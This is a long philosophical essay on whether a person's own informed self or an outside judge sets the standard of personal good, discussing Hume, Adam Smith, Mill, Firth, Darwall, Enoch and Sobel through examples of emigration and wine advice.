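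Richard Pettigrew replies that we can be uncertain about our own values just as we can be uncertain about the weather. Suppose Inês values staying in Lisbon at 6. From talking to other emigrants, she thinks there is a 70% chance that life in Toronto would be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 3. The expected value of going is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5, so going is slightly better, even though she can't yet imagine life there. This seems a good answer to the epistemic problem, because we can estimate what an informed self would prefer without having its experiences.

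Experiences that change what a person cares about are harder to deal with. Her new preferences may come from the change itself, as the vampires' delight may. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays unmarried she will prefer being married. She may be certain about what each life would be like, but her preferences still give her no stable standard. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and possible future selves, giving each some weight. The answer in Bykvist's example then depends on the weights, which she cannot find by learning more about marriage.

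### Limiting what the judge may pass on

The problems so far come from an ideal that nobody can meet. Tiberius's *Full Information and Ideal Deliberation* (1997) starts from choices people actually make, such as which college to attend, whether to marry, or whether to take in a parent who needs care, and asks what standards govern good deliberation about them. This is a good place to start because we can criticise someone for marrying without asking whether her fiancé wants children, but not for marrying without having lived through every alternative. A standard for deliberation can therefore take account of the time available, how hard it is to find out more, and how important the choice is. But what she chooses after deliberating well may not be good for her.

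Shemmer doesn't limit what the judge can know, but he does limit what it can recommend. Its advice must be justifiable to the actual person, or to someone that person could reasonably trust, and this requirement excludes a surprising amount of what the judge has learned from experience.

Suppose a man has only ever tasted chocolate ice cream, while his informed self has also tasted vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't justify wanting vanilla for him, because tasting vanilla caused the preference but gave no reason for it that connects with anything the man already wants. The petrol case is different because the man doesn't want to die and his informed self knows how to prevent it.

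A natural objection is that the man would like vanilla better if he tried it. Shemmer replies that this either relies on a standing desire for pleasure, which he again regards as circular, or appeals to a preference the man doesn't have. This reply is unconvincing, because the man may want to eat things he will enjoy, and a desire theorist can take that desire as given, like any other, without defining well-being as pleasure.

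A connection with the man's goals isn't always sufficient either. Suppose he once got a particular delight from some ice cream and wants it again, and his informed self reports that mangoes produce exactly the same delight. Shemmer says nobody else can verify that the two experiences are alike. He gives a more disturbing example of a gay man whose supposed informed self has had a heterosexual relationship and now finds homosexuality disgusting. This informed self claims that the disgust is the same feeling the man has had in other circumstances and wants to avoid. The man can't check this claim and would have good reason to distrust it.

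Shemmer doesn't offer the judge's restricted advice as the true measure of personal good, because most people think that an unfamiliar pleasure can be good for someone. His restriction is more plausible as a rule about when we should *act* on an informed self's supposed wishes. Without it, a person who claimed to speak for the informed self could justify almost anything by appealing to experiences that nobody can check.

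### What an outsider can find out

Whether an outside adviser knows more than Inês depends on the kind of knowledge. The outsider often knows more of the plain facts about the jobs. A counsellor in Toronto can hear, months before the news reaches Lisbon, that a hospital's best nurses are leaving. He may also know which questions to ask, just as a friend might have noticed that Patchett's businessman had no love in his life.

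The counsellor has a harder time finding out what Inês already wants. She knows without asking that a phone call with her father can cheer her up for a week, but he would have to learn this from her. He will also have trouble telling which facts are decisive. In the two-jobs example, a colleague's departure matters because of how much Inês depends on good company, and another nurse might hardly notice it.

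Neither of them knows at first hand what it would be like for Inês to live in Toronto. The counsellor has lived there, but with his own tastes and without a sick father in another country. But he can talk to a hundred nurses who have moved and a hundred who stayed. Together they have lived far more lives than one person could, and none of them had to forget one life before living another. Their reports leave out whatever words can't convey, and he still has to decide how one nurse's enthusiasm compares with another's regret.

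Rosati cites an argument by Gibbard that the problem of comparing different people's satisfactions arises just as much within a single person's life. If that is right, the informed Inês who remembers being both a nun and a surgeon faces the same problem as the counsellor with his two hundred nurses, even though the lives she compares are all her own.

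## What speaks for a judge who is someone else?

The counsellor's two hundred nurses give him better evidence than Inês has about how emigrating tends to turn out, but better evidence doesn't by itself make him the right judge. Most philosophers who chose an outside judge made the stronger claim that, for some questions, a person's own reactions are the wrong ones to consult, however well informed she is. They were mostly asking about art and morality, so we also need to ask how much of their case applies to personal good.

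### Hume's true judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, tries to reconcile two common opinions. One is that it is pointless to argue about taste, because a feeling doesn't represent anything beyond itself and so can't be mistaken. The other is that someone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is talking nonsense, as if he had said that a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume answers that beauty depends on human feelings, but that not everybody's feelings are reliable, just as a man with a fever wouldn't expect us to trust his palate.

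Hume holds that the feelings of "true judges" set the standard, and that such judges need five qualifications. One is delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. Hume illustrates it with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both say the wine is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

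A judge also needs practice, because first impressions are confused. He needs to have compared different works, because someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire their bright colours. He must be free from prejudice. If he is the author's friend or enemy, he has to forget it and consider himself as "a man in general", and if he is reading a speech to a foreign audience, he has to put himself in that audience's place. Finally, he needs good sense, to see what a work is for and whether its parts serve that purpose. Few people have all five qualifications, and the joint verdict of those who do is "the true standard of taste and beauty". Hume admits that it is hard to tell true judges from pretenders, but he considers this a question of fact, which we can argue about like any other.

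Hume's requirements of practice and comparison may look circular, because the judge seems to need experience of *beautiful* works, and we were relying on him to tell us which works are beautiful. We can avoid this by requiring wide experience of works of every sort. Hume's list then comes fairly close to the descriptive idealisation that Lewis wanted.

The key in the cask proves that the kinsmen really did taste leather and iron, but not that a hint of leather makes a wine worse, still less that it should put anyone else off drinking it. Hume himself says that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to its owner and his friends. "Supertasters", who have unusually many taste buds, find some foods bitter that other people enjoy. An ordinary diner who deferred to one might give up a favourite dish and gain nothing.

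### An impartial spectator and an experienced majority

Hume's friend Adam Smith proposed a similar judge for morality in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Suppose Inês has a brother, Rui, who will have to look after their father alone if she leaves. Each of them thinks the other is asking too much.

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe explains how Adam Smith would get from a quarrel like this to an impartial verdict. We approve of other people's feelings when we imagine being in their situation and find that our feelings match theirs. They judge us in the same way, and we gradually learn to see ourselves as they do. But real bystanders may be badly informed or have a stake in the matter, like an aunt who would have to help if Inês went. Because we want to deserve praise, not just receive it, we learn to imagine a better bystander, who knows the facts and has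 no connection with either side. Inês can then look at her interests and Rui's "with the eyes of a third person" and see that hers are no more important than his.

Adam Smith also calls this spectator "conscience". Because Inês imagines the spectator, it is easy to confuse with her informed self. But her informed self could know exactly how tired Rui is and still care much more about her own career, while the spectator can't give her career that priority.

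Whose interests the spectator considers also matters. A spectator who had absorbed the standards of a slave-owning society might be fair between slaveholders and never think of the slaves. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes a spectator who applies a society's own standards fairly from a universal one who takes everyone affected into account. The society's own spectator can allow manners to vary, as Adam Smith did when he noted that what counted as great politeness in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, while the universal spectator limits this variation, for example by ruling out slavery.

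In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others, not just greater in amount. He proposes that competent judges decide which of two pleasures is better. These judges need only know both pleasures and be able to enjoy both. They say which one they prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If nearly all of them prefer the same one, it is the better pleasure, and if they disagree, the majority decides. A pig's preference would not count against Socrates's, because the pig knows only its own kind of pleasure.

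Mill's judges have experience of both alternatives, which Inês can't get by thinking. But many people who have read poetry and watched football would rather watch football. Mill replies that people who abandon the higher pleasures have usually lost the capacity to enjoy them, through lack of time or opportunity. This is surely true of some, but if we can disqualify judges for preferring the wrong pleasure, the vote isn't evidence of which pleasure is better. A majority can also be a poor guide to an individual. If ninety out of a hundred nurses who have lived in both cities prefer Toronto, the ten who prefer Lisbon needn't be mistaken, and Inês may be more like them.

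### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952, Roderick Firth used the idea of an impartial judge to define rightness explicitly. On his analysis, to say that an act is right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He gives the observer six traits, and the table shows how they apply to the quarrel between Inês and Rui.

| Trait | What it means | What it prevents |
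|---|---|---|
| Omniscient about non-ethical facts | Knows every fact that is not itself about right and wrong | Approving of Inês's departure without knowing how ill her father is |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine all these facts vividly and simultaneously | Knowing that Rui is exhausted without grasping what that is like |
| Disinterested | Has no special interest in any particular person or thing | Siding with Inês in the hope of having her as a nurse |
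| Dispassionate | Feels no love, envy or anger towards particular people | Siding with Rui out of fondness |
| Consistent | Always reacts to the same act in the same way | Approving on Monday and disapproving on Tuesday |
| Otherwise normal | Is in other respects an ordinary human being | Having no recognisably human reaction at all |

Firth limits the observer's omniscience to non-ethical facts because an observer who already knew what was right wouldn't help us define it. Even so, he says that any plausible description of the observer will be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that this takes the observer too far from human sensibilities, making it unclear how we could know the observer's reactions or why they should bind or motivate us. Ben-Moshe therefore prefers a spectator whom actual people could construct from their own experience.

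Choosing a different person as judge doesn't avoid the difficulties of full information. Firth's observer has to grasp what every life is like, and Sobel doubted that one mind could do this. Rosati worried that a woman might disregard the wishes of her own informed self. Such a woman would presumably find it even easier to disregard those of a near-divine stranger who felt nothing in particular for her.

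### What an outsider can add

An outside judge can give people something to disagree about. Suppose Inês says that it would be wrong for Rui to leave Lisbon, and he disagrees. If each of them only meant that their own informed self would be for or against it, both could be right. Under Firth's definition, both are making claims about the same judge, an ideal observer, so they can't both be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can in this way explain genuine moral disagreement even though it ties moral claims to somebody's psychology. The explanation depends on all ideal observers reacting alike, which is open to doubt.

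Personal good does not similarly need a common judge. If Inês says "Toronto would be good for me" and a colleague says "Toronto would be bad for me," they aren't contradicting each other, and a theory shouldn't imply that they are.

An outside judge makes sense for some questions about art but not for others. A dispute about Milton and Ogilby is about the poems, so it makes sense to ask who is better placed to judge them. But Hume also recognises differences of taste for which no standard exists. Someone's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Hume writes that "we choose our favourite author as we do our friend", because his temperament suits ours. Choosing a city to live in seems much more like choosing a friend than like ranking Milton and Ogilby.

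Impartiality also matters more for some questions than for others. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation defending idealisation, argues that we need idealised judges in order to step back from our imperfect points of view and consider impartially what is good or just. Impartiality is clearly an advantage when Inês asks what she owes Rui. But when she asks what would be good for her, her special concern for herself isn't a bias that needs correcting.

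Different questions may need different judges. In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen imagines an entertainer, Lady Giga, who dresses very inventively and is mean to her assistants. She is admirable aesthetically but not morally. We can explain this by saying an ideal critic would endorse admiring her and an impartial spectator would not. An outsider could be the right judge of both her clothes and her conduct without being the right judge of whether her career is good for her.

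The outsider's experience and freedom from the person's blind spots are relevant to personal good too. A counsellor may see that Inês always underestimates how much she will miss people. But her informed self has full information and wouldn't make this mistake. We can therefore explain the value of the counsellor's advice by its helping her find out what her informed self would want, without making his own reactions the standard.

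Some blind spots, however, are not due to ignorance. A woman who despises herself may know exactly what would make her happy and not want it. Full information might not cure her of this, but someone who is fond of her already wants her to be happy.

### Why follow the true judges?

Even if Hume's true judges are right about art, it isn't obvious why anyone else should follow them. Suppose a man gets great pleasure from sentimental ballads and none from Schubert, while the judges prefer Schubert. He can grant that they have more practice and more delicate ears, and still ask why their preference should matter to him.

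Jerrold Levinson raised this question in 2002 and called it the "real problem" with Hume's standard. To sharpen it, he imagines "izeal" critics, whose characteristics we pick arbitrarily and who also enjoy some works and not others. We can't say that Hume's critics are better guides because they get more pleasure from art, since there may be many works, perhaps most, that they hardly enjoy. And if we say they are better because they enjoy *good* art, we are assuming the standard they were supposed to provide.

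Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, which he identifies by how long and how widely people have admired them. Hume had pointed out that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, still pleased Paris and London. Levinson thinks the best explanation of such lasting admiration is that these works have an unusual power to satisfy human beings. Ideal critics can fully appreciate such works, so they are good at recognising the same power in works that haven't yet stood the test of time. If the lover of ballads learns to hear what these critics hear, he will be able to enjoy greater satisfactions than he does now.

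This is a good kind of answer because it gives the man a reason he could care about. It also avoids circularity, since we can find out which works have lasted without first deciding which are good. But people may admire a classic partly because their teachers told them to. And what satisfies people in general may not satisfy him, so he might spend ten years on Schubert and come to respect the music without finding it satisfying.

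He could also lose something by succeeding. In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) describes Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is rather indifferent to Mozart and Monet. An ideal critic called Oscar offers him a perfected sensibility, with access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted, but he fears that he would no longer respond in the same way to what he now loves, much as a long journey can damage a friendship.

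Levinson thought the danger was becoming just like every other ideal critic. Riggle doubts that this matters much. He wouldn't mind if two thousand strangers turned out to have exactly his taste, and he can't see why wanting to be different should ever give someone a reason to choose Brahms over Schubert. Riggle thinks Oliver is really afraid of losing attachments that are an important part of his life. Such attachments can also make people less interested in other beauty. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that he loved the nature around his home and didn't envy the Italians their skies.

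Riggle notes that Hume never claimed that we should all try to become true judges. A person could consistently accept true judges as the standard of what is good in art and still choose not to live by their preferences. For example, Oliver can believe Oscar about Mozart and still listen to Radiohead at home.

So even in art, where outside judges have most to offer, we have to look at the follower to decide whether he should follow them. Levinson appeals in his reply to the satisfactions the follower could have, while Riggle bases his objection on the attachments the follower already has.

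### What someone who cares should want

The critics Hume describes attend to the work, and Firth's observer has no special feeling for anyone. An ideal observer might approve of Inês's staying with her father, but we couldn't tell from that approval how things would go for her. Feldman (2003), in *What is the Rational Care Theory of Welfare?*, distinguishes a life that is good for the person living it from one that is morally good or good for others. To judge whether staying would be good for Inês, we seem to need an outsider who cares about her in particular.

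Stephen Darwall offers one in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), the most developed account of personal good from an outside perspective. Dye, in *Welfare and Rational Care*, a review with the same title as the book, quotes his definition, which comes to this:

**Something is good for a person if and only if it is what one should want for her sake, insofar as one cares for her.**

The phrase "for her sake" excludes wants that are really about somebody else, such as a wish that Inês stay because her father needs her. A friend who wants the best for her, for her own sake, may regret that she is staying, even if he admires her for it.

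The definition also separates what is good for a person from what she has reason to want. According to the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, philosophers have usually understood welfare from the person's own standpoint, as something that gives her in particular a reason to pursue it. Darwall holds that her welfare gives a reason to anyone who cares for her. She may be one of these people, but she has no special position among them. If she despises herself, she may see no reason to pursue her own good, but it is still her good because someone who cared for her should want it.

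Darwall says that what is good for Inês is what a caring person *should* want for her, not whatever such a person *would* want. A theory based on what caring people would want would be a bad one, since some loving parents push their children into miserable careers. The "should" makes Darwall's account more like the fitting-attitude theories than like Lewis's, and because of it we can't apply the account just by studying how caring people react.

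The most obvious objection is that the definition is circular. To care for someone seems to be, at least in part, to want her to fare well, and faring well is what Darwall is trying to define. Shemmer made the same complaint about an informed self that is benevolent by stipulation. Darwall responds by leaving care undefined and arguing that it is a natural kind, a psychological state that exists whether or not we have a definition of it, as water existed before anyone knew its chemical composition. But if wanting someone to fare well isn't part of what "care" means, we should be able to conceive of a man who cares deeply for his daughter and doesn't mind at all whether she comes to harm, and he seems no more conceivable than a married bachelor.

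Darwall could perhaps concede that the two ideas are connected but deny that this is a fault. Mark Johnston argued in the 1989 symposium that when we are trying to show how concepts are connected, not to reduce one to another, a circular equivalence is objectionable only if it is trivial. Darwall's is not trivial, since it conflicts with the view that a person's good is what she herself has reason to want. But if the equivalence is circular, it is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what is good for Inês and hopes to find out by thinking about care.

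Another objection is that Darwall's account seems to reverse the order of explanation. If Inês is in pain, anyone who cares for her should want it to stop, and it is natural to say that they should want this *because* it would be good for her. On Darwall's account, it is good for her because they should want it. He can reply that the reason to want the pain to stop is simply that it hurts, and that calling relief good for her is a way of saying that such reasons exist. This seems a reasonable answer for pain, but it is harder to believe when we don't already know which facts about a person provide the reasons, as when we ask whether Inês would be better off with an adventurous life or a quiet one.

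To say what we should want for people, Darwall adds what he calls the Aristotelian Thesis, that it is good for human beings to engage in activities in which they appreciate things of real worth or merit. An example would be a nurse who sees the worth of her patients and takes pride in caring for them well. But Darwall treats pleasure as something that such appreciation tends to cause, not as a part of it. So it seems a life could be full of appreciation and also thoroughly boring, and most people would doubt that such a life was good for the person living it. Calling it good would bring back the kind of alienation that led philosophers to start from the person's own reactions.

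James Griffin, in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), has a more basic doubt. Darwall uses "welfare", "interest", "well-being" and "benefit" as synonyms, and Griffin isn't sure that they express a single notion. His doubt seems reasonable, because someone who cares for a dying friend may want him to be comfortable, keep his dignity and have his last wishes respected, all for his sake, and it isn't clear that these are all parts of a single thing, his welfare.

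### Three ways to advise someone who dislikes oak

A smaller decision makes it easier to see what care adds to expertise. The example is invented, and the dilemma it leads to doesn't come from any of the authors above.

Clara wants a dozen bottles of wine to drink at home. She dislikes the vanilla taste that oak barrels can give wine, but the expert in the shop loves it.

If he goes by his own taste, he will recommend an oak-aged Rioja, which he considers the best wine he has. If he has all of Hume's qualifications and every other true judge agrees with him, he is right about the wine, but Clara will probably pour it down the sink.

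The expert might instead go by Clara's taste, and recommend what she would choose if she knew the wines as well as he does. Clara has been refusing all barrel-aged wine. The expert knows that old barrels add very little flavour, so he suggests a white wine aged in them, and she loves it. Like Lonnie-Plus advising Lonnie, he keeps her aim and corrects her mistake about how to achieve it.

If he advises Clara because he cares about her, he will also want to know what the wine is for. If she says that she has been sleeping badly and drinks alone most evenings to help with it, he would advise her to buy two bottles and see a doctor. If she says that her friends all collect Rioja and she feels left out, he could suggest that she try to acquire a taste for oak. His advice doesn't follow directly from his own taste or from hers.

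The first two ways of advising Clara suggest a dilemma for any outside judge of personal good. If the adviser adopts all of her dispositions, has full information and reasons correctly, he will give the same answer as her informed self, except where her dispositions leave the answer open. A theory of her good then seems not to need him. If he keeps some dispositions of his own, then wherever his answer differs from that of her informed self, she can ask why she should care what he thinks, just as the lover of ballads asked about the true judges.

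Even if a theory of value doesn't need the expert, Clara may still need him in the shop. Her informed self doesn't exist and can't recommend anything, while the expert is standing in front of her. If he knows her taste and the wines, he may be her best way of finding out what her informed self would choose. An outsider who accepts the first half of the dilemma can still be very useful, provided that he claims only to find out what is good for her.

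An outsider who prefers the second half has to give Clara a reason. He could tell her she will come to enjoy the Rioja. That is a good reason if it is true, but he is then relying on how she would respond, and so on her own dispositions. He could say it is a finer wine, but that is a claim about the wine, not about her good. Or he could say he is advising her out of care, which gives her grounds to trust his motives, but people who love us often give bad advice.

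Darwall has a further option, because an adviser can adopt some of a person's dispositions and not others. Suppose Clara thinks she doesn't deserve anything nice, so she always buys the cheapest bottle of wine and drinks it even though she dislikes it. She has no false beliefs about wine, so an expert who adopted all her dispositions would keep selling her that bottle. If her self-contempt would survive full information, her informed self would also want her to keep buying it. Someone who cared for her would go by her taste in wine, ignore her self-contempt, and want her to have the white wine.

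This seems the right answer, and the adviser can give Clara a reason for it that isn't alien to her, because she will enjoy the wine when she drinks it. Her palate determines which wine he should want for her, and his care for her is why he should go by her palate and not her contempt. This also helps with the problem Tubert left open, of how much weight an adviser should give to each of the person's desires. The adviser may have to plan around a craving or a violent urge, but that doesn't mean anyone should want to satisfy it for the person's own sake.

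Care doesn't settle every such question. Clara might have to drink wine she dislikes for a year before she learned to like oak, and she would then be glad she had done it. Two people who cared for her equally could disagree about whether the year was worth it, because one might give more weight to what she enjoys now and the other to what she could come to enjoy.

Clara's informed self could also care for her. If we required it to care in the same way as the outside adviser, it would choose the white wine too. This requirement would make the theory circular as a definition of her good, but Darwall's definition faces much the same objection. The outsider therefore contributes care in her case, which gives him an advantage over her informed self only if that self doesn't care for her.

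## Does the judge make things valuable or find out that they are?

Suppose a hundred nurses each predicted five years ago whether emigrating would be good for them, and the counsellor made his own prediction about each nurse. Suppose his records show that he was right about eighty of them, while only sixty were right about themselves. If a judge's reactions only track value, this is a good reason for Inês to trust his judgement more than her own. The best judge is then whoever is most reliable, whether that is Inês, her informed self or a stranger.

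Suppose reactions constitute value, so that a life is good for a nurse *because* her informed self would favour it. Then "right" in these records means matching what the informed self would favour, and the counsellor scored eighty by correctly guessing this for eighty nurses. He can be better at this than the nurses, but not better than their informed selves, who have nothing to get wrong. Any judge whose reactions settle what is valuable would be infallible, even a man with a fever, so we can't say that we chose the informed self because it is reliable.

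Railton treats Lonnie-Plus as a detector of what is good for Lonnie. He can therefore say that more knowledge makes Lonnie-Plus a better detector, but a good doctor might detect the same facts. Defenders of the informed self who want to give it an authority that no doctor could have must say that its reactions make things good for the person. But then it is no longer obvious why the self has to be informed.

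### Repairing a watch that can't be wrong

David Enoch turned this puzzle into a general objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005). He targets every theory on which an idealised judge's reactions constitute value, including theories of morality and of reasons for action. In his reply, Sobel describes the objection as a dilemma. A theory that gives authority to our actual desires is easy to motivate but has hopeless results, as with the doomed marriage. Idealising those desires improves the results, but the only good reasons for doing so assume that value doesn't depend on desire.

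Enoch compares idealising a judge with repairing a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. But if the reading on my watch determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, because whatever the watch showed would be correct. The natural reason for informing Inês before we ask what she wants is that informed people make fewer mistakes. Enoch thinks this reason is available only if her reactions track a value that exists independently of them.

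A theorist could say instead that idealising gets plausible results. For example, once the woman is informed, she no longer wants to marry her sweetheart. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised theories always give the right answer. But in principle many other theories could fit the same cases, so he thinks the idealisation is ad hoc unless there is some further reason to accept it.

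Sobel doubts that either reason explains why philosophers idealise. Critics often complain that we can't know what a fully informed person would want, so someone rigging a theory to confirm what he already believed would be unlikely to choose this one. This is a fair point about the philosophers' motives, but it doesn't give them a better reason to idealise.

Lewis had suggested a different reason for using ideal conditions, which appeals to how we justify our judgements in practice. When Inês isn't sure whether Toronto would be good for her, she imagines life there more fully and then trusts her reaction more. Lewis's ideal conditions take this practice to its limit. Enoch replies that we need to explain why people do this. He thinks they believe, perhaps falsely, that some things are valuable independently of anyone's reactions, and they expect vivid imagination to help them find out which.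 So even our practice of justification supports a judge who tracks value.

This explanation is less convincing for matters of taste. Sobel observes that this is where we most readily let a person's desires settle the question, and where people usually know very well what the options are like. Few of us think that Inês is trying to discover an independent fact when she tries coffee and tea to see which she prefers.

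Finally, a theorist could admit that our practice assumes independent values and propose to revise it. On this view, there are no such values, but we can keep most of our practice by taking "good for Inês" to mean what an informed Inês would want. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against this version. He thinks it may have other problems, but its defenders can explain why they idealise. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, subjectivists such as Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton have typically offered their theories as revisions of this sort.

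Enoch's challenge favours an outsider only if value is independent of everyone's reactions and the outsider is better at detecting it. The challenge also applies to Firth's ideal observer. If his reactions constitute rightness, why does he have to be omniscient and dispassionate? The revisionary answer is open to either judge too. People who are thinking of emigrating both imagine the move for themselves and ask others about it, and a theorist who wants to preserve that practice could start from either part.

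### A careful test of ice cream

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked the best reason for idealising. To find out which flavour of ice cream Inês likes best, we would ask her to cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. We could even run the test double-blind. None of these precautions requires us to know in advance which flavour should win, but they aren't arbitrary, because they make sure that Inês is reacting to the ice cream itself.

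So the test does aim to be accurate about what each flavour is already like for her to eat, but not about how good it is. Similarly, we inform Inês about Toronto to give her an accurate idea of living there, and her desires then determine whether it would be good for her. Sobel borrows a phrase from Sidgwick, who wanted the person to have a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what she would be getting.

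Sobel also has to explain why desires based on such a forecast should have special authority. A subjectivist thinks that whether Inês benefits from Toronto depends on whether she wants Toronto. If the city she longs for is a snowy, friendly place that exists only in her head, there is a good sense in which she doesn't want Toronto. We often talk this way when someone gets what she asked for and finds it wasn't what she "really" wanted. On this view, the appeal to information comes from the theory itself, because if desire is what matters, it is natural to ask whether the desire is for the thing as it actually is.

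He mentions another defence, in the spirit of Hume, but sets it aside. On this view, desires can't be true or false, but reason can discover facts, so perhaps the most rational desires are those someone forms in the light of all the facts. This would support full information more directly, but it doesn't seem to be what subjectivists had in mind, since neither Williams nor Lewis asked for full information.

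Enoch had also argued that subjectivists ought to begin with actual desires. He thinks that if what is good for Inês has to suit her, it has to suit her as she actually is. Sobel replies that a good needn't be alien to someone because she doesn't want it yet. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Similarly, travellers ask locals who share their tastes which restaurants are good, and it would be very odd to refuse the advice for fear of acquiring alien desires. Besides, if all actual desires had authority, so would the cravings that a smoker wishes he didn't have. Subjectivism would then lose its one supposed advantage, that it prevents a person's good from being alien to him.

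This seems a good reply to Enoch, but it justifies only idealisations that help people see their options accurately. It could perhaps justify Harsanyi's calm state of mind, as a kind of clean palate, but it doesn't justify requiring the informed self to be benevolent, since that self learns nothing about Toronto from its goodwill towards Inês.

The reply also depends on a forecast that Sobel had earlier doubted anyone could have. In one of his examples, a judge who has tried many possible first kisses can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anyone would. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this justification if it can't provide a perfect forecast. Ice cream makes the problem look easier than it is, because a spoonful of vanilla barely changes the person who tastes the next flavour.

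An expert could run the ice cream test, probably better than Inês could, but she has to do the tasting. If the expert tasted everything himself in perfect conditions, his desires would also be for the flavours as they really are, but we couldn't learn *her* favourite from them. So the argument about accuracy applies equally to both judges. On Sobel's defence, only a person's own informed reactions constitute her good, because he assumes from the start that her good depends on her desires. Locals who recommend restaurants are just informants. Kauppinen points out that the defence also has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value.

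Enoch maintains his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel's reply. He observes that philosophers who think our responses constitute normative facts usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. He had already asked Noggle, who favours the desires that people identify with most strongly, why some desires should count and others not.

We can ask Sobel this too, because accuracy isn't the only good quality a desire can have. Suppose Inês has wanted to live by the sea since childhood, but has a slightly rosy idea of what it is like. She also wants a new kettle, and that desire is perfectly informed. It would be strange if only the kettle could be good for her. Perhaps Sobel should say that accuracy determines how far the sea is really what she wants, while strength and importance determine how much she wants it. He already allows that a desire can be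 more or less genuinely for its object. But then a very important desire with a small mistake could count for more than a trivial desire with none, and Inês might not need anything close to a perfect forecast.

### Idealising to stay out of trouble

The organisers of a song contest can choose the jurors carefully even though the jurors' votes are what make someone the winner. They may turn away people who have taken bribes simply because they expect bribery to cause quarrels and drive singers away, not because they worry that these people would overlook the real winner.

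Kauppinen defends idealisation in a similar way, drawing on Hume and Adam Smith. People begin with immediate reactions such as desire, anger and admiration, and if they always act on them, they get into trouble by their own standards. Kauppinen's examples include ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage and a distrustful community. So people learn to discount reactions that arise in some conditions and defer to those that arise in others. The ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids this trouble, and we can identify it without assuming that it detects facts about value that were already there.

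Different problems call for different judges. If everybody judges from self-interest and sympathy with their own friends and family, they will find it hard to live together. They can avoid this by judging as an impartial spectator would. People who rely on untrained taste may end up bored, and they can learn from an experienced critic. But someone who picks a drink that doesn't quench his thirst has failed to get what he wanted for himself. He needs to gather information, think about what he will want later and make his desires coherent. Since people's desires and circumstances differ, the ideal judge of personal good will differ from person to person.

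On this account, an outsider's reactions make things morally or aesthetically valuable, while a person's own informed reactions make things good for her. But the argument about personal good supports whichever judge most reliably stops Inês from frustrating her own desires. A counsellor guided by those desires might do this as well as her informed self, so the argument doesn't quite show that her own reactions make things good for her.

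Enoch could also question the desires that define the trouble. Kauppinen says that we are motivated to avoid quarrels and boredom, but these motives are as uncorrected as any others. If we use them to show that some of our desires need correcting, we need to explain why we don't have to correct the motives first. Kauppinen could reply that they would survive correction. This is plausible for the wish to live in peace, but less so for the dislike of garish wallpaper, since some people sincerely enjoy it.

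Another problem is what it means for an ideal judge to endorse an attitude. Suppose someone's sincere admiration for Kim Jong-un would save a hundred people. An impartial spectator would surely be glad of the admiration, but that wouldn't make Kim admirable. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem, because saving lives is a reason to admire him that has nothing to do with whether he deserves it. Kauppinen answers that to endorse an attitude is to favour acting on it *successfully*. Admiring someone disposes us to emulate him, and no impartial spectator would want anyone to succeed in behaving like Kim. The spectator would therefore be glad of the admiration without endorsing it.

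Kauppinen also considers a case where the admirer must emulate Kim to save the hundred people, but is too powerless to harm anyone. He replies that the spectator would favour only an unsuccessful attempt, and that favouring this still wouldn't be endorsement.

In *Idealization and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, Brunero raises two problems for how Kauppinen handles an objection he foresaw. Brunero also gives a counterexample involving admiration and shows how to construct similar ones for other attitudes, including guilt and shame. An invented case shows how the proposal might go wrong. A man's only distinction is that he always wears yellow socks, and a donor will pay for a hospital if somebody admires him for this and manages to do the same. An impartial spectator would be delighted to see a second person wearing yellow socks, but the first man still isn't morally admirable.

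Counterexamples of this sort are most serious for the outside-judge view, because an impartial spectator has to assess attitudes like admiration, guilt and shame. For personal good, the main attitude is desire. If the donor offered to pay Inês to move to Toronto, her informed self would be right to count the money in favour of moving, since the move would be good for her as a means. The theory would be wrong only if it implied that the money made living in Toronto good for her in itself.

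### Doing without the informed self

Enoch and most of his opponents assume that a theory based on actual desires will give the wrong results. Lin (2021) disagrees. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, he describes his paper arguing that subjectivists needn't appeal to what people would want if they were fully informed or fully rational.

Sobel's pineapple example suggests how a subjectivist might avoid idealising. Suppose a person benefits from getting something if she wants it while she has it. Then pineapple is good for Sobel because he will want it while he is eating it, and we don't need to consult an informed version of him. The doomed marriage is the reverse case, because the woman will stop wanting to be married once she is.

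Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, instead counts only what people actually want for its own sake. He treats disappointment as a sign that the person never wanted the thing for its own sake. Perhaps the woman wanted only the happiness she expected from the marriage.

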